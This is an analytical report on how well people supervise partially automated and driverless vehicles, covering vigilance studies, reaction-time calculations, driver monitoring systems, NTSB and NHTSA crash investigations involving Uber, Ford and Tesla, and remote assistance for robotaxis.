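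Another remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation like the earlier one, over three half-hour sessions. Everyone was poor at detecting the automation's failures for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes, either on a fixed schedule or because their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. Once the automation had resumed, both groups detected significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it does not show how often an operator would need to take over in a working day.

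A third method is Threat Image Projection, airport software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners who spot one that it was a test. Airports use the results to monitor screeners' performance and give more training to those who do badly. Becker and colleagues examined whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

In their third experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. The T and the O each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a target and gave feedback on them, the students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.0% without the extra displays, so they missed about a quarter fewer. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often in the extra displays, but did not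 inspect more shapes before giving up.

Planted targets help people find targets that look similar but may not help them find others. In the second experiment, when all the planted targets were of one kind, people became better at finding that kind but not the other. Similarly, supervisors who practise on missed pedestrians might remain just as likely to overlook a lost track or a car that brakes for the moon. In the fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain it.

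It is less certain that the students became better at telling targets from other shapes. Becker and colleagues think they did, because false alarms did not increase. But the false-alarm rate in these experiments was only around 1%, so an increase would have been hard to see. A shift in criterion alone that raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6% would have raised a false-alarm rate of 1% to just 1.8%. In seven earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only one of several remedies that worked, and false alarms increased with them. The eye-tracking results are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed.

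Becker and colleagues measured the benefit while planted targets were still appearing, so their results don't show how long it would last without them. Planted targets may also be no better than a second screener. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Vehicles pose a further difficulty, because nobody can safely make a car on a public road ignore a real pedestrian to see whether the driver reacts. Engineers could plant failures in a simulator, on a closed track, or in recorded scenes that a supervisor watches between journeys. They could also briefly remove a detected person from the operator's display while the car still responds to that person. This would test whether the operator compares the display with the road, but would also teach operators that a person missing from the display is usually a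 test.

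## Do drivers notice in time that the car has not seen something?

A driver using partial automation can see a stopped lorry ahead and still not know whether the car has detected it. A miss looks the same as a correct detection until the car should start braking, when the driver has to infer the miss from the lack of braking. People may also overestimate the car's perception. Drivers surveyed by Garcia and colleagues overestimated AI's ability to read maliciously altered road signs.

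### How long a driver can wait

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Emergency braking at 6 m/s² stops it within 75 m. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers another 45 m first, so the driver must decide to brake at least 120 m from the obstacle. A car that detected the obstacle and braked gently, at 3 m/s², would start braking 150 m away. The driver therefore has 30 m, or one second, to notice that the car has not started braking.

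In general, if v is the speed, g the car's usual deceleration, e the deceleration in an emergency and r the driver's reaction time, then

time to notice = (v / 2) × (1/g − 1/e) − r

| Speed | Car would begin gentle braking at | Driver must decide by | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 150 m | 120 m | 1.0 s |
| 72 km/h | 67 m | 63 m | 0.2 s |
| 54 km/h | 38 m | 41 m | None: 0.25 s too late |
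| 36 km/h | 17 m | 23 m | None: 0.7 s too late |

Below about 65 km/h, the driver has to decide before the car would normally start to brake. Drivers who wait to see whether the car reacts will be too late to stop, but without waiting they would have to brake for every obstacle, including those the car has detected. A car that brakes earlier and more gently gives its driver more time. At 108 km/h, a car that usually brakes at 2 m/s² would allow 3.5 seconds instead of one second.

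The driver also has to know where the car normally begins to brake. If that point varies between 150 m and 130 m, a driver who sees no braking at 140 m can't tell whether anything is wrong, and by 130 m only a third of a second remains to decide. A driver who decides one second too late at 108 km/h still hits the obstacle at about 68 km/h. Steering can avoid a collision later than braking can, but only if there is free space beside the obstacle.

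### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail the 76 drivers in the last two experiments. These drivers supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The vehicle in front then suddenly left the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car about 60 m, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

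With the reaction time and brakes assumed above, a driver needs about 61 m to stop from 70 km/h, so braking would have worked only for someone who decided at once. Drivers had more time to steer. All 55 drivers who avoided the object steered around it, and six of them also braked.

The researchers had told every driver to watch continuously and warned them that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long received reminders. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

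| Group | Drivers who crashed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Could take hands off | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Met the inflatable car | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Met the garbage bag | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 21 of 46 | 46% |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 of 30 | 0% |

Drivers did no better at avoiding the inflatable car than the garbage bag, which some might have thought harmless. In questionnaires afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite the instructions, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act.

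The object first came into view over a crest, 11 seconds away, before the vehicle in front hid it again. In the video recordings, drivers who crashed generally showed surprise later than those who avoided the object. Drivers typically showed surprise around 7.5 seconds before reaching it, and this timing did not differ significantly between those with high and low trust. But drivers with high trust began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for drivers with low trust.

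Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they had crashed or steered late. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. They also cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues that did not rely on these ratings. It compared adaptive cruise control, which slows for the vehicle ahead, with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed. When the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than users of the ordinary system. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle grow larger in their view before they act. This doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object, though they may have been following the traffic more closely.

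Drivers who had to hold the wheel did not steer significantly earlier than those who did not have to. The groups were small, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, and holding the wheel may help more with other failures. In a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues, drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel, and more of them then corrected the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning.

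The 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road. The track had no other traffic, and a test leader sat in the car. On the other hand, these drivers had only half an hour to get used to the automation, while an owner may have had years.

### Silent failures in simulators

Researchers can stage more dangerous failures in a simulator. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later under partial automation than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard.

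Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six silent failures each, with hazards such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car. In 32 of the 218 events they analysed, the driver did not take over. The average takeover came 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

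A car already braking at 6 m/s² can stop for a stationary obstacle 1.1 seconds away only if it is travelling below about 48 km/h. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered and counted the takeover as successful. Some of those takeovers might have ended in a collision if the simulation had continued.

These drivers also had good reason to expect failures, because they had practised on one and then met six in a single drive. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who repeatedly meet a few kinds of failure may become highly practised at responding to them. A driver whose car fails for the first time after months of use would probably do worse.

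Three quarters of Wang's participants had a head-up display that could reveal a miss before the car was due to brake. One version drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third showed both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it. Drivers with the boxes alone rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers without a display did. The planned path mainly raised trust, by 16 points on its own and by 21 with the boxes, even though the car failed in every event.

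Drivers who reported better awareness were more likely to take over, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped by improving awareness. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had intervened. The experiment had only 12 drivers for each version, too few to show much about which display is best.

Even drivers who notice a failure sometimes have too little time to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the automation reached its limit in a curve. None of the 32 drivers stayed in their lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to bring their hands to the wheel. In a second scenario, the car braked without reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it by pressing the accelerator, although the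 researchers had given half the participants the kind of information found in car manuals.

The automation can also resist a driver's attempt to correct it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study with 24 drivers in which the car repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist it had not detected. In one design, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel. In the other, the automation let go once the driver pushed hard enough. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said that resistance from the wheel weakened their sense of control. The drivers knew that failures were likely, so the study shows more about how they correct the car than about whether they notice a failure.

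### Takeovers with and without a warning

A warning removes the hardest part of the driver's task, which is working out whether something is wrong. The driver then only has to decide what to do. Most research on takeovers has studied this easier case. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 takeovers in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on factors such as how urgent the situation was and what else the driver was doing.

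At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond covers 82 m before braking and another 75 m while stopping. The warning would therefore have to come at least 157 m from the obstacle, slightly before the car would have begun to brake gently.

We can't use these times to estimate how quickly drivers respond to a silent miss. Researchers time a prompted response from the warning, but a silent miss has no warning to time from, and drivers who never respond can't be included in an average response time. A fair comparison would test drivers in the same scene with and without a warning. Pipkorn and colleagues propose adding a warning to their test-track scenario and expect drivers would then act earlier, but they have not tested this.

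Drivers sometimes catch silent failures on real roads. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets. One driver, waiting to turn right, suspected that the car would drive at a woman standing by the crossing, and it turned towards her when the light changed. Another saw the car's display show a passing train as a row of lorries and then as nothing, and braked when the car accelerated towards the train. A third noticed an object in the road only because a passenger pointed it out.

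All three had something besides the car's failure to brake to alert them: a suspicion, a display or another person watching. Interviews like these can't show how many failures drivers overlook, because people can describe only the ones they know about.

### Attention on ordinary roads

A driver looking at a phone has even less chance of using the one second in the example. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) analysed four sets of recordings of everyday driving. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was active than when it was available but switched off. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that drivers in one of the three groups Reagan and colleagues followed were distracted for more than 30% of the time they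 used the automation.

Suppose a driver looks away 30% of the time, in two-second glances. In 30% of silent misses, the driver will be looking away when the car should begin to brake. In half of those cases, or 15% of all silent misses, the driver will look back only after the available second has passed. In the rest, the driver will have less than a second to understand what is happening.

The automation may not be responsible for all the extra distraction. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may choose roads on which they would have picked up a phone anyway. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, drivers used partial automation more than 70% of the time over six to eight weeks, but used it less when driving was demanding. A larger project, described in the foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted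 Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), uses recordings of over 230 drivers, for up to 18 months each, to find out whether drivers switch the automation on because they plan to do something else or are getting sleepy.

Crash statistics have not shown that partial automation makes up for the distraction. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, from June 2026, quotes IIHS vice president Jessica Jermakian as saying that the institute's data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Front crash prevention, which warns or brakes when a collision is close, has reduced front-to-rear collisions by 50%. The lack of benefit from partial automation doesn't support the idea that a car and a supervising driver reliably catch each other's mistakes, though it doesn't prove that partial automation causes crashes.

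### What driver monitoring can measure

Many cars with partial automation monitor the driver and issue a reminder when attention seems to lapse. Sensors in the steering wheel register touch or turning force, and cameras track the eyes or head. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. These systems can only infer attention from behaviour.

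Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot used only steering force to detect whether drivers had their hands on the wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders in just over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. In half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

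The drivers soon learned how the reminders worked. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. By that measure the drivers became more compliant, but around the reminders they also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner. Sixteen escalations ended in a lockout, but 12 of those involved the same driver, so the total is a poor guide to how the other 13 drivers behaved.

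*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) reports more favourable results for a different system. Over 14 months and 354,768 miles, drivers responded quickly to its alerts, and the researchers found no sign that drivers grew used to the alerts. The two results are compatible, because the Tesla drivers also responded faster over time. A quick response shows that the alert worked at that moment, but it doesn't show that the driver was watching the road a minute earlier.

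Most reminders also come too late to interrupt a glance away from the road while the car is missing something. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one of the better systems gave audible and visual alerts about six seconds after the driver disengaged, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels 180 m. Seven systems did not combine two kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds, or 450 m at that speed. Reminders can therefore protect against a silent miss mainly by getting drivers into the habit of watching the road before it happens.

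How closely drivers watch the road earlier in a journey does seem to matter. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the test-track drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the half hour before the object appeared. A camera that tracks attention over a whole journey might therefore identify some of the drivers most at risk. Checking where drivers looked at the critical moment would not have identified them, because nearly everyone was looking at the road by then. Victor and colleagues report that their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

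To detect a wrong expectation, a monitoring system would need a sign that the driver is preparing to act. Wang and colleagues recorded drivers' brain activity during their simulated failures and found that those who reported better awareness had a larger drop in one type of brain wave. They suggest that cars might eventually use such signals to adapt their displays. The relationship is currently far too weak to judge an individual driver by. Awareness, trust and display type together explained only about 5% of the variation in the signal, in a laboratory where drivers wore 32-electrode caps.

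## What have investigations of crashes under human supervision found?

Crash investigations examine failures on real roads, whereas experiments test how people respond to staged failures, often minutes after researchers tell them that failures are possible. Two US agencies investigate these crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs a crash, determines its probable cause and recommends changes, but does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety, and its defect investigations can lead to recalls. An NTSB final report contains findings, whereas an open NHTSA investigation contains allegations that the agency is still examining.

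### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the Uber test car hit her at 63 km/h. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software made of her in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
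|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane or staying still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
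| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

According to the NTSB, the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, although Molloy and McDermid write that it did so 1.2 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software predicted a collision. Until then, it had repeatedly discarded the record of her movement, and its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

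Even then, the car did not brake. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to give the software time to check the hazard or the test driver time to take over. The car gave no alert during the delay. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and in that case it was designed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

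The test driver looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the journey. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

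To find out whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, the NTSB started from the point where the car came out of a curve, 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's, and the streetlights made her visible. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. A driver who noticed her earlier, in the curve, would have had up to about four seconds to brake.

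The lower figure is a conservative estimate. Police thought the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² there, so it needed about 22 metres to stop from 72 km/h. It could therefore have travelled for another 2.6 seconds, covering 52 metres, before it had to brake.

The NTSB concluded that this would likely have been enough time for an attentive driver. That is plausible but not certain, because drivers in the test-track experiments had about three seconds at a similar speed, and more than a quarter of them hit an object they were looking at. A test driver trained to expect failures might do better, especially when the obstacle is a person.

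### How Uber supervised its test drivers

The driver had completed three weeks of training, which included dummy pedestrians stepping into the road. She had since driven the route 73 times with the automation on. Even without a serious failure, that many trips would rule out only failure rates above about one in 24, by the rule of three. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The recordings fit that description but can't show how the habit developed, since she had put the phone in place before the drive began.

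Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver, who then had to look away from the road to record events on the tablet. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because supervisors checked so few videos, that number doesn't show how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

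Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its automation was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test on a closed course also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down considerably before hitting it. Without this braking system, Uber relied more heavily on the driver's attention to prevent a crash.

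The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars and removed the braking delay. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

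### Two Ford drivers whom the car rated as attentive

Unlike the Tempe car, which was a prototype, Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that customers can use without touching the wheel on mapped highways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it ran into stationary cars at night, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no sign of braking or evasive steering by the drivers or the cars.

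| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h (roadworks) |
| Clear view along the road at that speed | About 12 s | About 5 s, less while a car ahead blocked it |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s, as recorded | Mostly on the central screen | On the windscreen throughout |
| Last known distraction alert | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
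| Monitoring system's rating in the last 5 s | Attentive | Attentive |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for a total of about a second at most, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". A woman driving without cruise control had changed lanes to avoid the same stationary car, she estimated, 5 to 15 seconds earlier.

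The monitoring system rated him as attentive because it issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five, or 96% of the time, without triggering an alert. At 120 km/h, the car travels 160 metres in 4.8 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road, but a picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The system could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at an object between her and the road. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit.

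Neither driver could have relied on the car to deal with the obstacle. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this limit to prevent needless braking for signs and bridges that the sensors mistook for stationary vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Drivers who had often felt the car slow behind moving traffic had good evidence about that function, but none about whether the car would stop for a stationary vehicle on a fast road.

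Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, remained on but would activate only at the highest of six confidence levels (0 to 5). In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The moving car sent a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but investigators could not tell whether the driver received it. The NTSB concluded that the collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled either situation.

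The NTSB attributed both crashes to drivers who failed to respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, it also cited impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and listed excessive speed as a contributing factor. Investigators could not interview either driver, so they inferred overreliance from where the drivers looked and how they behaved. The evidence for it is stronger in San Antonio, where police found no sign of intoxication, than in Philadelphia, where the driver might have crashed even without automation.

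The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system count repeated short distractions and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road. Ford responded, in a statement quoted by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. The lack of equipment failures is consistent with the findings, because the monitor's timer and the limit on cruise control worked as Ford had designed them. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported at the end of March 2026 that the case was pending with no trial date.

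### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA had already found a similar pattern in a much larger set of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. The investigators identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. They concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do.

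In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and changed the software to encourage drivers to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall was adequate. Some vehicles had crashed after receiving the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

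The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is also partial automation despite its name, concerns a different problem. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and it added software to detect when conditions such as glare or fog had degraded the cameras' view. This software is a runtime monitor, and the driver depends on its warnings.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and that this step typically precedes a recall.

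NHTSA alleges in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD missed the problem or warned the driver too late. In each of those crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

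If the allegation is correct, the perception system missed a vehicle without warning these drivers, and the monitor that should have revealed the system's weakness failed to detect it. The drivers could presumably see the fog or glare, but not how much it had affected the cameras. Since people tend to assume that an AI sees as they do, a driver who can make out the car ahead may assume that the cameras can too.

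Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This doesn't mean it would have prevented any of them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know which vehicles had received the update.

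In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards.

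Another question concerns Tesla's public statements. The letter lists 15 examples, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked about texting while using the system, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Such statements could encourage drivers to trust the system too much, although the letter gives no evidence that any of the nine drivers had read them.

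Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the March upgrade, according to Transport Topics. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer its letter, in which the agency still refers to an "alleged defect" and asks whether Tesla intends to issue a recall.

### What crash files leave out

Every crash in these files is one that the supervisor failed to prevent. If H is the share of dangerous failures that supervisors catch, then

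crashes = dangerous failures × (1 − H)

Nine crashes could result from 10 dangerous failures if drivers caught only one, or from 9,000 if they caught 99.9%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the distance driven in each mode, which would give a crash rate. But a low crash rate could mean that the system rarely fails or that drivers are good at catching its failures.

H can't be calculated from the number of distracted drivers in crash files either. Suppose drivers look away 30% of the time, and miss 60% of dangerous failures when looking away and 10% when watching the road. They then catch 75% of failures overall, and 72% of the crashes involve a driver who was looking away. If both miss rates were ten times lower, at 6% and 1%, drivers would catch 97.5% of failures, but the share of crashes with a distracted driver would still be 72%. Comparing that share with how often drivers normally look away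 can show that distraction raises the risk, but not how well people supervise the system.

Successful interventions seldom leave a record that anyone examines. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the automation alerted the driver that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. We know this only because the NTSB investigated the crash. She was also responding to an alert rather than detecting a silent failure herself.

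In the Fords, the monitoring module stored a few seconds of data only if the airbag system activated, the driver slowed suddenly or emergency braking engaged. A driver who noticed a stationary car early and steered gently around it would have left no record there. Hard braking might have triggered a recording, but to read it, investigators needed Ford's help and a tool that is not on sale, and nobody retrieves this data from cars that have not crashed.

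Companies don't hear about every crash either. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was active in the 30 seconds before the crash, such as those that kill someone, set off an airbag or require a tow. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. By the end of 2025, Ford had reported 35 crashes under the rule. It listed its cars' wireless data as the source for only two, and the driver had reported one of those, according to the crash description. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data kept it from consistently identifying all crashes, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

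A driver's intervention can itself be recorded as a crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, a test driver hit a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane. The NTSB lists this as one of two incidents in which Uber's car hit something, although the driver may well have prevented a head-on collision.

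## Can remote staff judge a scene for a driverless vehicle?

Driverless taxis and trucks have no on-board operator, but their companies employ people to help them remotely. A remote assistant looks at a scene through the vehicle's cameras and says what is there or what the vehicle could do next. The vehicle sends a request for help, so the assistant doesn't have to notice that something is wrong. The hard part is understanding an unfamiliar street from a screen within seconds and answering correctly.

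### Advice, supervision and driving

Unlike a remote assistant, a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. A remote supervisor watches one or more vehicles continuously and has to step in unprompted, so they face the same problem of noticing failures as an on-board operator, but with a poorer view.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says its remote staff may only give advice, for example at an unusual road closure (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants neither drive its cars nor watch them continuously. Zoox's staff do monitor its robotaxis but give guidance only on request.

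Tesla goes further. It told Markey in a letter that, as a last resort, staff can take over a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 16 km/h. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 3 km/h, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training.

Delay matters most in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

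On railways, the distance a remote driver can see may matter more than the delay. The Dutch train, which control-centre staff could drive from their desks, needs 247 metres to stop from 80 km/h. A delay of half a second adds 11 metres, and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 33. To stop in time, a remote driver would therefore have to recognise a person on the track from about 290 metres away. Whether they can depends on the camera and on how much detail is lost in transmission.

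### How a request works

Motional, another robotaxi company, describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends a remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car's software checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds no danger.

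At Waymo, software assigns each request to someone certified for that type of question. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. When a person does answer, the response arrives in "a matter of seconds", and the assistant then returns to a pool to await a request from another car.

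Transmission takes up little of that time. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Suppose an assistant in the Philippines decides from the first picture and takes five seconds to answer. With half a second of transmission, the answer reaches the car 5.5 seconds after it sent the picture. A child walking at 1.4 m/s covers almost eight metres in that time, more than the width of two lanes. So the car has to check for itself that nobody has stepped into its path since it sent the picture.

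An assistant who is new to a scene also lacks the context a driver gains while approaching it. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, some participants were slow to decide after the expert system failed, even though they had been present throughout. Researchers could test how much this missing context matters by showing assistants the same scenes with different amounts of the preceding video and measuring their accuracy and response times.

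Asking a person is still worthwhile because people can do better than machines on images where the machines' confidence is low. But remote assistance doesn't protect against a silent failure, because the vehicle sends no request.

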